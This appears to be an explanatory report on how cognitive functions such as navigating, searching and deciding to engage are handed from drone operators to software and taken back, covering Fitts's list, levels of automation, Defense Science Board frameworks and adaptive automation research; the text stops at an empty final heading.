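# Delegating Cognitive Tasks from Operator to Machine in Military Robots

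## What the operator of a military robot does, and what it means to hand a task over

A military robot is a powered machine that carries no crew and does its work in the physical world, such as an aircraft, a tracked vehicle or a boat. Under plain remote control, the operator does the thinking: watching a camera picture, steering, and making sense of what appears on the screen. Over the past few decades, engineers have moved parts of this work into software, such as holding a course or picking out a vehicle in a video frame, and have left a person in charge of the mission as a whole. Each piece of this mental work is a cognitive function, and delegation means giving one to the machine within stated limits. Armed forces want delegation because radio links break, operators tire, and a machine that needs constant steering occupies at least one person for as long as it runs.

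### One flight and its mental work

Two soldiers sit in a shelter behind the front line and launch a small fixed-wing drone to look for enemy vehicles along a road. One flies the drone and the other works the camera. This pair is invented and simplified from real crews, which are often bigger. In Ukrinform's *Leleka UAV Strengthens Ukrainian Reconnaissance, Inflicts Enemy Losses*, four men operate a Leleka-100, a Ukrainian aircraft that weighs up to five kilograms and can fly for four hours. The crew in ArmyInform's *50 kilometers under surveillance* (2026) has a pilot who also navigates, a camera operator and an analyst. These crews' accounts supply the details of the pair's work.

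The Leleka's pilot keeps the aircraft steady, and he and the camera operator navigate together. The camera operator told Ukrinform that the ravines and small woods of Kharkiv region look so alike that the crew can always drift slightly off course. So the men name woods after their outlines (one might be "the giraffe"), and whoever is watching the monitor calls out the name to tell the pilot where the aircraft is.

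Searching the picture and recognising what is in it are two activities, though they feel like one. Searching means choosing where to point the camera and noticing that something is there, while recognising means working out what it is. A pilot interviewed by ArmyInform recalled seeing a vehicle drive into a hangar, which he found suspicious and reported to the duty officer. The officer sent an FPV drone, a small attack craft that its pilot flies through an on-board camera, and there was an artillery piece inside. Nobody had seen a gun from above; the crew had recognised a vehicle and guessed the rest from where it went.

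The operator also has to deal with faults. On a flight that Ukrinform watched, at eight degrees below zero, the Leleka began to sink and lose speed. Enemy fire was a possible cause. The most experienced crew member took over the controls, turned the aircraft round and caught it by hand when it returned. The crew found ice on the wings and the lens. Climbing above the icing layer was the obvious remedy, but it would have ended the search because cloud would have blocked the camera's view of the ground. One person was watching for faults and replanning at the same time, under time pressure.

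The last task is deciding whether to act, which for a reconnaissance crew mostly means deciding what to report. ArmyInform's analyst needs a few seconds to determine a target's position, which he then enters in Delta, the Ukrainian forces' shared digital map. Separate strike crews see it there and carry out the engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against a particular target.

| Cognitive function | What the two-person crew does | What software might do instead |
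|---|---|---|
| Keeping steady | Corrects for gusts and loss of height | Holds height and attitude |
| Navigating | Matches the ground to the map | Flies between set points |
| Searching | Points the camera, notices movement | Scans the picture and flags changes |
| Recognising | Tells a truck from a tank | Attaches a label to an object |
| Replanning | Chooses another route or turns back | Computes a new route |
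| Watching for faults | Notices falling speed, asks why | Compares readings with normal values |
| Deciding whether to act | Reports, ignores or, in an armed crew, attacks | Reports or engages within preset limits |

Crews already shift these jobs among themselves. In hromadske's *Russians are just lying there, no one picks them up*, a pilot and an engineer drop explosives from a small quadcopter. The crew once had a navigator to work with coordinates, but the pilot now does that as well. Delegating a task to a machine redistributes work in the same way, except that a human navigator can notice when the purpose of the flight has changed, while software can detect only what its designers equipped it to detect.

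### Steering and supervising

If the two soldiers do all seven jobs themselves, they are teleoperating. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), the US standards institute NIST defined teleoperation as a mode in which an operator away from the machine uses sensory feedback to either control its moving parts directly or continuously set it small goals. It reserved "remote control" for the simpler case in which the operator watches the machine directly, as a hobbyist watches a model aeroplane. Everyday usage doesn't distinguish between the two terms. In both modes, the machine needs nearly constant input from a person.

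In supervisory control, the person sets goals, watches, and steps in when necessary, while the machine does the continuous work in between. Suppose the pilot marks five points on a map and the aircraft flies from one to the next. He no longer flies the aircraft, but he now has to plan the route, monitor progress, and find out what is wrong if the aircraft strays.

Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory presented results from an early set of field trials at the workshop that produced the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). Over 600 kilometres of runs, experimental ground vehicles covered 93 per cent of the distance without help at one site and 96 per cent at an urban one. They ran without help for a smaller share of the time, about 88 per cent, presumably because the stretches that needed a person were the slow ones. Interventions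 lasted one to three minutes.

NIST treated supervisor and operator as separate roles. A supervisor gives tasks to one or more robots and can assign an operator to a robot that has a problem. The operator solves it if he can and returns control. One person may fill both roles. The pilot of the small drone supervises while it flies the planned route and becomes a teleoperator again when ice forms on the wings. The National Research Council warned that each of these roles makes its own demands on perception, movement and thought, so delegating a function changes a crew's work but does not necessarily reduce it.

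### Two definitions of autonomy

The meaning of "autonomy" is disputed. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, has defined it twice, and the two definitions lead to different conclusions about simple cases.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defines autonomy more broadly, as a capability, or a set of them, that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing.'" For its own purposes, the Board counted any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous. It traced the engineering sense of the word to the spinning-ball governor, a device that regulated steam engines without exercising judgement.

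Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. This definition could apply to a junior officer as well as a computer, and the Board remarked that no machine and no person is autonomous in the strict sense. It also distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones, which the earlier panel had not done. An automated system follows prescriptive rules with no room for deviation, while an autonomous one must put together different courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

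Suppose the drone loses contact with its crew, and its lost-link behaviour, the instruction it carries for that event, is to fly straight back to the launch point. This is autonomy under the 2012 rule, because the crew has delegated the return, but automation under the 2016 test, because the drone is following a fixed rule. If the software instead compares several ways home against the wind and the remaining battery charge and picks one, the drone is autonomous under both. David Scheidt of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory drew a similar line at a conference covered by C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet. He called joystick flying teleoperation and waypoint flying automatic, and reserved "autonomous" for systems that handle situations their designers had not worked through in advance.

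The wider sense is more useful for studying delegation, because in both versions of the flight home the pilot has given up the same job and now relies on something else to do it. The narrower sense still matters because it reflects how far a crew can predict the machine. A soldier can memorize a fixed rule, but not a choice that depends on wind, charge and whatever other inputs the software uses.

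There is also disagreement over whether autonomy is a property of the vehicle. NIST treated it as one, defining it as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act towards the goals that people assign. The Defense Science Board objected in 2012 to treating autonomy this way, and based a framework for designers on that objection. The example of a drone supports the Board's view. A drone may navigate without help but be unable to tell a tank from a tractor, so calling the whole aircraft "autonomous", or denying that it is, gives a commander very little information.

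To hand over a function, somebody therefore has to specify which function passes to the machine, within what limits, what happens when the machine reaches them, and how a person takes the function back. The drone might be set to follow the road, stay below the cloud, turn for home at a set battery charge, and give up the controls whenever the pilot moves the stick. The pilot remains responsible for the flight throughout.

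### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes what the person can still do. A person is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for approval of each action, *on the loop* if he can watch and stop it, and *out of the loop* if he can do neither after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. The Pentagon's remaining category, the autonomous weapon, can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention. This category is not quite the same as "out of the loop", because it is defined by what the weapon can do without a person, and someone may still be watching.

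These terms also describe individual functions better than whole aircraft. The small drone's crew can be in the loop for reporting a target and on the loop for navigation at the same time. When the radio link breaks, they are out of the loop for every function, whether or not anyone planned it.

The hardware doesn't determine the operator's role either, because the same machine can have an operator in the loop or on the loop, depending on what its owners permit. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, a person had to make the final decision on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop.

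Even governments have not settled on a vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The American categories come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter.

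### Remote control from Tesla to the Predator

Early remote control moved the operator away from the danger but left him nearly all the thinking. According to Struijk's *New Design Philosophy in Military Robotics*, the inventor Nikola Tesla was describing radio-controlled boats and torpedoes by 1897. In 1898 he showed a small working boat to the public in New York. He could see the boat as he steered it, and he thought the next step would be control beyond the limit of vision.

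In the Second World War, German troops used a cable to steer the Goliath, a low tracked vehicle carrying about 100 kilograms of explosive, towards tanks and strongpoints. The Soviet army had radio-controlled "teletanks" armed with flamethrowers and machine guns. According to Struijk, both armies used these vehicles to keep soldiers out of danger.

American crews took the step Tesla had foreseen with the Predator, an aircraft they flew over the Balkans from 1995. A pilot and a sensor operator worked from its camera picture, eventually from another continent. The Defense Science Board observed in 2012 that unmanned systems of this generation performed the functions of manned ones "off-board over a communication link". The crew on the ground did most of the thinking, but waypoint navigation was already reducing their workload, and some organisations let the aircraft take off and land automatically.

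Progress after that was slow for some years. In 2016 the Defense Science Board found that people still remotely operated the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges that today's drones still depend on a continuous link to a person to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and counts three to six people behind a single FPV strike. It also says that software for recognising targets and helping with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. A drone can take over one or two functions in this way and still be useless without its crew.

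### The claim of a new stage

In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board suggested that systems which let an operator or commander delegate specific cognitive functions "would appear to be an important milestone" between remotely controlled robots and autonomous ones. The division of functions between human and machine may change during the mission. The Board was discussing ground robots, which have difficulty both crossing rough terrain and using force within the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire. It tied the milestone particularly to the difficulty of using force within those rules.

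The claim is that military robotics enters a new stage once a person can hand over single functions and take them back. The novelty must be that the operator can delegate one function without the others and revoke that decision while the mission runs. Delegation itself is older, since some weapons followed or chose their own targets long before 2012.

For the two soldiers and their drone, that would mean letting the aircraft navigate on the way out while they do the searching themselves, then taking navigation back when the speed starts to drop. A manual can easily give them the right to take it back, but that right is useful only if the link still works and the pilot, who has not been flying for the past hour, can tell quickly enough what the aircraft is doing.

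## How designers divide the thinking between person and machine

An engineer who wants a drone to do part of its two soldiers' work has to choose which of the seven functions to give it, and how much of each. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this choice function allocation and have proposed methods for it since 1951. The early methods compare people with machines or place a system on a scale from manual to automatic. In 2012 the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to stop using such scales to plan new systems and offered a framework based on individual functions instead.

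### Fitts's list

The American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control in 1951. He and nine co-authors included 11 statements about what people and the machines of the day each did better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in their original form. Shortened, they are:

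| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
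| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who takes the list literally gives each function to the side that performs it better. On the drone, the autopilot holds height, and the crew does the inductive reasoning, such as suspecting a hangar because a vehicle has just driven into it. Replanning in icy weather doesn't fit either column, because software can calculate a climb out of the ice, but a person has to realise that a camera above the clouds is useless for this search. The list doesn't allow for functions that the two sides share, or that pass from one to the other in mid-flight.

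Fitts's list has also aged. He and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that reasoned inductively, through machine learning, and that beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. Software has since moved much further into the column of human strengths. Fitts himself called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The deeper problem, he argued in 1962, is that anyone who understood exactly how a person performs a function should be able to build a machine that does it equally well. On that view, the column of human strengths merely records what psychologists have yet to explain.

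Other critics object to the idea that a machine can take over one job from a person without changing the rest. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who later sat on the Defense Science Board's task force, argued in 2002 that using a computer's strengths creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. The 1951 report had already urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down, and it suggested that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of his skill.

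De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what engineers do, which is generally to automate what machines do better and leave the rest to people. That describes most automation fairly well, but it doesn't help with a new function whose performance nobody has measured. In *Enough Fluff*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paper, Kaliardos (2022) argues that no general theory can predict which functions engineers will manage to automate. He wants planners to rely on tests of a specific function in a specific environment. For the drone, that means testing the recognition software in flight over the kind of road, and in the kind of weather, that the crew expects.

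### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's group also distinguished four degrees of automation, from people working with better displays to fully automatic control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the levels as guidance for design.

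Most researchers now use wording that dates from 2000 and concerns a single decision. The right-hand column below applies it to a drone with a low battery.

| Level | What the computer does | The drone's return flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The pilot reads the gauge and turns back |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every route home |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the best three |
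| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the shortest |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It turns when the pilot confirms |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It turns in ten seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It turns and reports the change |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The pilot must query the new course |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so | The software determines whether a message appears |
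| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It turns, whatever the pilot does |

The scale combines several quantities in a single series of numbers. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 in whether the person must approve or can only veto, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. A drone at level 9 may choose its route with the same software as one at level 7 but report less. A crew is in the loop at level 5, and at level 6 it is on the loop until the countdown ends.

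The ten levels also mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out, whereas a lot of automation only gathers or sorts information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level, anywhere from manual to automatic. The small drone might have these settings on one flight:

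| Stage | Navigating | Finding and reporting vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: instruments measure position and height | Low: the operator points the camera |
| Analysing it | High: software computes how far the aircraft has strayed | Medium: software labels likely vehicles and the operator checks them |
| Deciding | Medium: software picks the heading between points that the crew has set | Low: the crew decides whether to report |
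| Acting | High: the autopilot turns the aircraft | Medium: software enters the position on the shared map once the crew confirms |

No single number describes this aircraft's autonomy. If the pilot takes the controls because of ice, deciding and acting become manual in the navigation column, but the other column doesn't change.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose levels of automation as well as describe them. The designer picks a candidate level for each stage and considers how it will affect the operator's workload, situational awareness, trust in the machine and skill. If the candidate still looks acceptable, the designer weighs how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do, and adjusts the level. This last step matters most for an armed drone, because a wrong label does little harm while a person checks it but can kill someone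 once software decides and acts on it.

### The Board's case against levels

By 2012, military planners were using a scale meant to describe automation to plan its development. The Defense Science Board found that the armed services, and even groups within one service, were spending time and money on defining autonomy and on roadmaps that used levels as milestones. It traced most of these efforts to popular versions of Sheridan's scale. The Board thought planners had wrongly concluded that automating means handing over a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that the levels are separate steps of increasing difficulty.

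The drone's functions can each be at a different level, so a roadmap that includes a "level 6 vehicle" does not specify which functions will be at level 6.

The Board was more worried that developers who treat a level as the goal build the computer functions it requires and neglect less visible work, such as showing operators and commanders that the machine is still pursuing the mission's priorities. The armed forces then need extra people to fill the gaps, and the system copes badly with anything unforeseen. The Board called such designs brittle. It also thought that levels encouraged an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders, who came to see autonomy as a sealed box instead of something people supervise.

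Almost any flight will show that one vehicle can work at several levels at once. The claim that roadmaps produced brittle designs has weaker support. It rests on the task force's judgement of the programmes it reviewed, without a comparison between those that used levels and those that didn't. The Board also reported that the Pentagon had rushed many systems to war with too little training and support, which could explain some of the same failures.

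### Whose function it is

The Board wanted designers to start from the people who do the work. It sorted cognitive functions by echelon, the level of command that performs them. The vehicle or sensor operator controls movement, works the sensors, handles communications and monitors the machine's condition. A section or team leader plans and replans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the wider situation, plans for different scenarios and manages contingencies. A computer can take over or share any of these functions, and the best division may differ between launch, search and return.

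In the Pentagon's programs, developers had put most of the autonomy into the operator's echelon, particularly into navigation. Commanders' staffs still assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, even though each aircraft might carry several combinations of sensors and weapons. The Board considered planning software well suited to that job. It also warned that more autonomy in one role makes coordination with the others more important. For example, if the small drone automatically reports every vehicle it labels, its crew has less to do, but whoever reads the shared map has more reports to sort.

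One of the Board's examples, which closely resembles that of the two soldiers, was small aircraft that often had a crew of two, one flying and one watching raw video. These aircraft flew either by direct teleoperation or between a handful of GPS waypoints. The Board believed that existing software could replace the pair with one part-time operator who looked after several aircraft. The operator would name a class of object and an area to search. The software would plan a flight path based on the aircraft's performance, the camera's field of view and resolution, and the terrain, and would alert the operator when it found a match. According to the Board, a laptop of the time had enough computing power for this.

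Delegating the video is the doubtful part, because an operator who no longer watches it depends on software that detects the objects its designers have modelled. That software might well flag a vehicle on a road, but it would need something more to flag the vehicle's disappearance into a hangar as suspicious. An operator who saw only the alerts might never learn of it.

### Five trade-offs

The framework also deals with side effects. The Board compared added autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do but can burst if designers ignore five trade-offs.

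*Fitness* is the balance between optimality and resilience. An algorithm can be optimal only for situations its designers have modelled, so tuning a system closely to those situations makes it more precise there and more brittle elsewhere. Commanders then tend to plan up to the limit of the new capacity. The Board cited American drone surveillance as an example. Planners had expected to need 20 orbits, or continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. These figures show that demand exceeded what the system was designed for, but they are weaker evidence about optimality, because a force could run short of people at 85 orbits whatever algorithms it used.

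Designers have to balance efficiency against thoroughness in how software handles plans. Efficient software saves computation by relying on expectations, so it may follow a plan after the situation has changed, or detect the change and fail to find a useful alternative. For example, the drone could keep searching its road after the enemy vehicles had turned off into the woods. The Board proposed giving software a representation of the plan's purpose, so that it could check progress against that purpose and use more computation or a different algorithm when the plan stopped working. The Board gave no figures for this trade-off.

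The Board used *impact* for the choice between centralised action, which concentrates decisions and resources in one unit, and distributed action, which spreads them across several. (A bulleted summary by the Board appears to swap the descriptions of impact and perspectives, so this report follows the Board's table and longer discussion.) Distribution allows the right echelon to respond, and a vehicle on a stealth mission may need more autonomy on board. But distributed action requires coordination. If three drones fly over the same road, somebody has to make sure that one truck isn't reported three times. Operators may lose track of machines that act separately, while commanders who keep too much control end up micromanaging single vehicles. The Board offered no measurements here either.

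*Perspectives* concerns the trade-off between local and global views. A camera that shows one junction in detail misses the rest of the road, and an aircraft that stays up for hours collects more video than anyone can watch. The Board reported that the Predator's growing output had increased the number of analysts needed by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The 5 per cent figure is hard to interpret, since most surveillance video probably contains nothing that a foot patrol needs. The greater need for analysts is better evidence that collecting more data can add to the thinking people must do on the ground.

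The Board's remaining trade-off, *responsibility*, is between short-term and long-term goals. If designers delegate well, soldiers can concentrate on the mission and trust the machine with its immediate tasks. Otherwise, soldiers spend their time managing the machine, or units pass risk and blame to one another. As an example, the Board said that letting the Predator take off and land itself could save 30 per cent of its operating costs. This saving is a good reason to automate landing, but it has little to do with conflicting goals.

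The Board had figures for three of the five trade-offs, all from large American drones, but none of these figures measures the trade-off itself. The Board recognised part of this problem when it called for a formal measure of brittleness. Without such measures, a designer can use the framework to find a drawback that others have overlooked, but can't calculate whether a particular delegation is worthwhile.

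In *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, Robin Murphy, one of the task force's two chairs, later applied the framework to the rescue operation after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida. The operation involved about 600 drone flights. Only the mapping missions used autonomous flight, and people still had to process the results by hand. The squads passed over an American model with the most advanced automatic obstacle avoidance and chose drones that were reliable, suited to many jobs, and easier to carry, fly and recharge. Processing the data for rapid sharing was harder than flying. Murphy concluded that the rejected model optimised one capability without optimising the system. She called the framework a good start, but her account illustrates it without testing it, since she already knew how the operation had gone.

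### The defence of levels

Levels of automation remained in use after the Board criticized them. The engineering body SAE sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the FAA has used three categories to describe future urban air transport. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to models of how people and automation interact. David Kaber, whose paper opened the debate, acknowledged that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep the levels and describe them in more detail, including how each one affects the operator's performance, workload and awareness.

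A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that routine performance improves as machines do more, but people cope worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2017) re-examined it in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and argued that the evidence came largely from the wrong people and tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments had included anyone other than students.

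Jamieson and Skraaning listed rank correlations between the degree of automation and performance for those four studies, on a scale from −1 (performance falls as automation increases) to +1 (performance rises). For routine performance, the correlation was +1 among airline pilots, about −0.8 among military personnel routing unmanned aircraft, and 0 in the other two studies. Their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators also gave 0 for performance, but the operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, contrary to the meta-analysis.

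Five studies are too few to settle the matter, and a zero here means only that the experimenters found no statistically reliable difference, which can also happen when a sample is small. Still, the results make it risky to apply predictions from student experiments directly to a military control station. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that levels of automation may support useful predictions for simple work.

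Experience in aviation supports the critics on complex work. Several airlines taught their pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels but later revised it, because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations. Kaliardos showed how much detail SAE's six levels leave out. He counted three driving functions, each with a normal and a fallback mode, and each with or without an assessment of whether conditions are suitable. Separating decisions from actions brings the total to 24 states. If each state could be assigned independently to a person or a machine, there would be 2^24 arrangements, or nearly 17 million. Most would be pointless, but six levels are too few to distinguish even the sensible ones. He also noted that the FAA may examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions when approving an aircraft design, and does so without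 using automation categories.

Defenders of levels responded by claiming less for them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could address some of Kaber's concerns about design. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as one design choice among several, which designers set separately for functions such as guidance, object recognition and targeting, and which can change over time. This meets the Board's objection to giving a whole vehicle one fixed level. It doesn't by itself resolve the Board's main complaint, that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Researchers also still disagree about whether the level can be used to predict how the operator will perform.

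In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) later matched the rival methods to stages of development. He placed the original levels in the concept phase, when engineers are still working out which divisions of labour are feasible. For detailed design and testing, he recommended methods such as co-active design, in which designers study how person and machine depend on each other and refine the arrangement with prototypes. He based this scheme on a review of the methods and did not test them against each other.

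For a military robot, the evidence favours using each method for a limited purpose. Fitts's list is useful for a first sketch if someone replaces its 1951 assumptions with current test results. Designers can use the ten levels to specify who has authority over one decision, so an order might set level 6 for turning home and level 5 for reporting a target. The four stages are better for comparing designs, because they show where a person still checks the machine. The Board's framework can help officials look for extra staff and coordination costs outside the vehicle during a procurement review. Designers need trials with trained crews to learn whether a pilot can do the work the design leaves to him when there is ice on the wings and the aircraft is sinking.

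## Handing a task over and taking it back during a mission

A crew that can delegate individual functions also has to reassign them during flight. Suppose the two soldiers have flown their drone by hand to the start of the road, and the camera operator notices wheel tracks leading into a wood and wants the pilot to study the picture with him. The pilot can do that if software navigates for the next few minutes, but he will want to take navigation back if ice starts to form on the wings.

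### One handover, step by step

Here the pilot triggers the handover by judging that searching is temporarily more important than flying. The trigger can also be an event, such as the aircraft reaching a marked point, or a measurement, such as one showing a drop in the pilot's performance.

The person or software receiving the task then has to be ready for it. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a system that passes the steering of a ground robot back and forth between a person and software. The system works only if each side will give up or accept control, and if the side receiving control can correct whatever has gone wrong. To be ready, the drone's autopilot needs a good position fix, a usable map and enough battery charge for the route. A person's readiness is harder to check, because a webcam can show that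 he is facing the screen but not whether he has understood what is on it.

The pilot also has to give the autopilot its limits. These include a ceiling below the cloud and the battery charge at which to turn for home. He might also set a strip 300 metres wide along the road and a time limit of 15 minutes. Inside the strip the autopilot may turn and circle, but it may not descend, and it may not follow a vehicle out of the strip. When the time runs out, the aircraft circles and sounds a tone.

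Both soldiers now need confirmation that the autopilot has control. When software changes the mode of Chiou and colleagues' robot, the operator hears a spoken message and the alarm that signals engine failure in an aircraft, and sees a notice on the screen. Some designers also require consent. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) mentions a scheme for robots used in manufacturing in which one side proposes a transfer of control and the other must agree before it happens. This prevents unexpected transfers, but it takes time, and an operator too badly injured to respond can't consent.

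The pilot supervises while the autopilot flies. Sheridan described supervision as a repeating sequence of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) point out in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* that how much the pilot has to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were. For example, a pilot who forgets to set a ceiling has to keep watching for cloud.

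Taking the task back is usually the hardest step, because the pilot has been looking at a wood and no longer knows the state of the aircraft. A good display can help. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports a US Air Force experiment in which people switched from one drone's camera to another's. Some saw an abrupt cut. For others, the picture zoomed out to a wide synthetic view, then zoomed in on the new scene for about five seconds. The slower transition helped people decide where to point the new camera, even though they had to wait for it, and the results favoured letting them steer the wide view themselves. If the radio link has broken, the aircraft follows its lost-link behaviour instead of returning the task to the pilot.

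### Which functions move in each phase

The Defense Science Board divided a typical mission into initiation, implementation and termination, and found different uses for autonomy in each. The middle column of the table is based on the Board's findings, and the right-hand column applies the Board's scheme to the two soldiers.

| Phase | What tends to pass to the machine | What the crew keeps or takes back |
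|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Planning the route, preparing for contingencies, taking off | Choosing the purpose of the flight and the limits of each delegation |
| Implementation | Flying between set points, watching for failures and changes, replanning | Searching, judging what an object means, flying by hand in trouble |
| Termination | Flying home, landing, sorting the collected data | Interpreting the pictures, landing a damaged aircraft |

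The crew can set limits calmly during initiation, but most reasons for changing them appear during implementation. The Board thought that autonomy could also help adapt a plan to new targets, bad weather or a fault in the vehicle. The crew may then have only moments to change what it has delegated, and a control station that allows changes only through the pre-flight menu will be of little use.

The Board also expected people and software to exchange roles across levels of command. For example, if the soldiers' commander redirects the drone to a bridge, the autopilot's strip along the road is out of date, and someone has to cancel it before the aircraft turns back towards the wood.

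### Who decides when to switch

With adaptable automation, the operator decides when a function passes between operator and machine. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, which the pilot can adjust at any time. With adaptive automation, the system makes that decision. Mixed initiative allows either side to start the change. Chiou and colleagues define this strictly, requiring that each side have the authority to intervene and seize control, so a drone that only suggests switching on its autopilot would not qualify.

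Adaptable automation is easier to predict because tasks change hands only when the operator reassigns them. Its weakness is that he must recognize that he needs help when he is already overloaded. Adaptive automation can help him without being asked, but the software needs some sign that he is struggling.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists the possible triggers for a handover: mission events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiological state, a model of how the operator works, or a combination of these. Events are the simplest trigger. For example, an aircraft might activate all its defences at the start of an attack run. But planners have to foresee the event, and the trigger works the same way whether the pilot is overwhelmed or has nothing to do.

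The three researchers tested a performance-based trigger in simulated reconnaissance missions lasting about five minutes. Each participant looked after one drone and one ground robot. When the drone detected a possible target, the participant had six seconds to zoom in and label it. The robot stopped seven times for a decision, sometimes because a log or a ditch lay in its way. Participants had to answer radio messages within five seconds. They also had to report when an icon on the map changed position, which happened occasionally. People often miss such changes. In an earlier experiment by Durlach with a military map display, detection fell from 79 to 37 per cent when a window closed at the same moment as the change.

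Participants worked under three conditions: no automation, target-recognition software that was always on, and the same software switched on only if their detection of map changes fell below a threshold. Both forms of automation improved change detection and situation awareness, and reduced workload. The adaptive form improved change detection and reduced workload significantly more than the constant one.

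This is good evidence that timing matters, at least in short missions. The trigger would be harder to build for a real drone, because the simulation could compare each participant's reports with a list of planned changes, and a crew in combat does not press a key whenever an icon moves. It is also possible that any change in automation makes the operator more alert, whatever prompted it. Other researchers compared performance-based changes with changes on a timer, in a simulation with several drones, and found no significant difference in performance. However, automation levels had changed more often in the performance-based group, so the trigger was not the only difference between the groups.

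### Calling a play

Setting bounds takes time, which discourages operators from delegating when they are busy. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a solution called Playbook, modeled on team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players already know their parts. An operator likewise calls a named plan and adds as much detail as he wants.

For the two soldiers, the plan might be "search road". The pilot can mark the road and leave everything else to the software. If he has another minute, he can also tell the aircraft to start at the northern end, look at the bridge first and return by four o'clock. The software stores the plan as a hierarchy of tasks (fly out, search, return), each with several permitted methods. It chooses methods for whatever the pilot left open and warns him if his instructions conflict, for example if the battery will not last until four.

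Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a company that worked on such interfaces, compared them to a supervisor working with a human subordinate. The two share a language, and the supervisor chooses when to hand out work, which makes Playbook a form of adaptable automation. The company also acknowledged that there was little experimental research on people supervising unmanned vehicles, particularly with help from automation.

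Another advantage of a play is that the crew can agree on its limits before take-off and rehearse them. But the crew can only call plays that are already in the playbook. For anything else, the pilot has to build a new plan or take the controls.

Language models may make the vocabulary more flexible. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a planner for robots that take apart electric-car batteries. Operators can change the objective in ordinary language while the robots are working, and a second language model and a consistency check examine the resulting plan. A workbench is a much more orderly setting than a road behind the front line. A pilot who types a free sentence also has to check how the software interpreted it, because the sentence lacks the agreed meaning of a fixed play.

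### When both sides can take the controls

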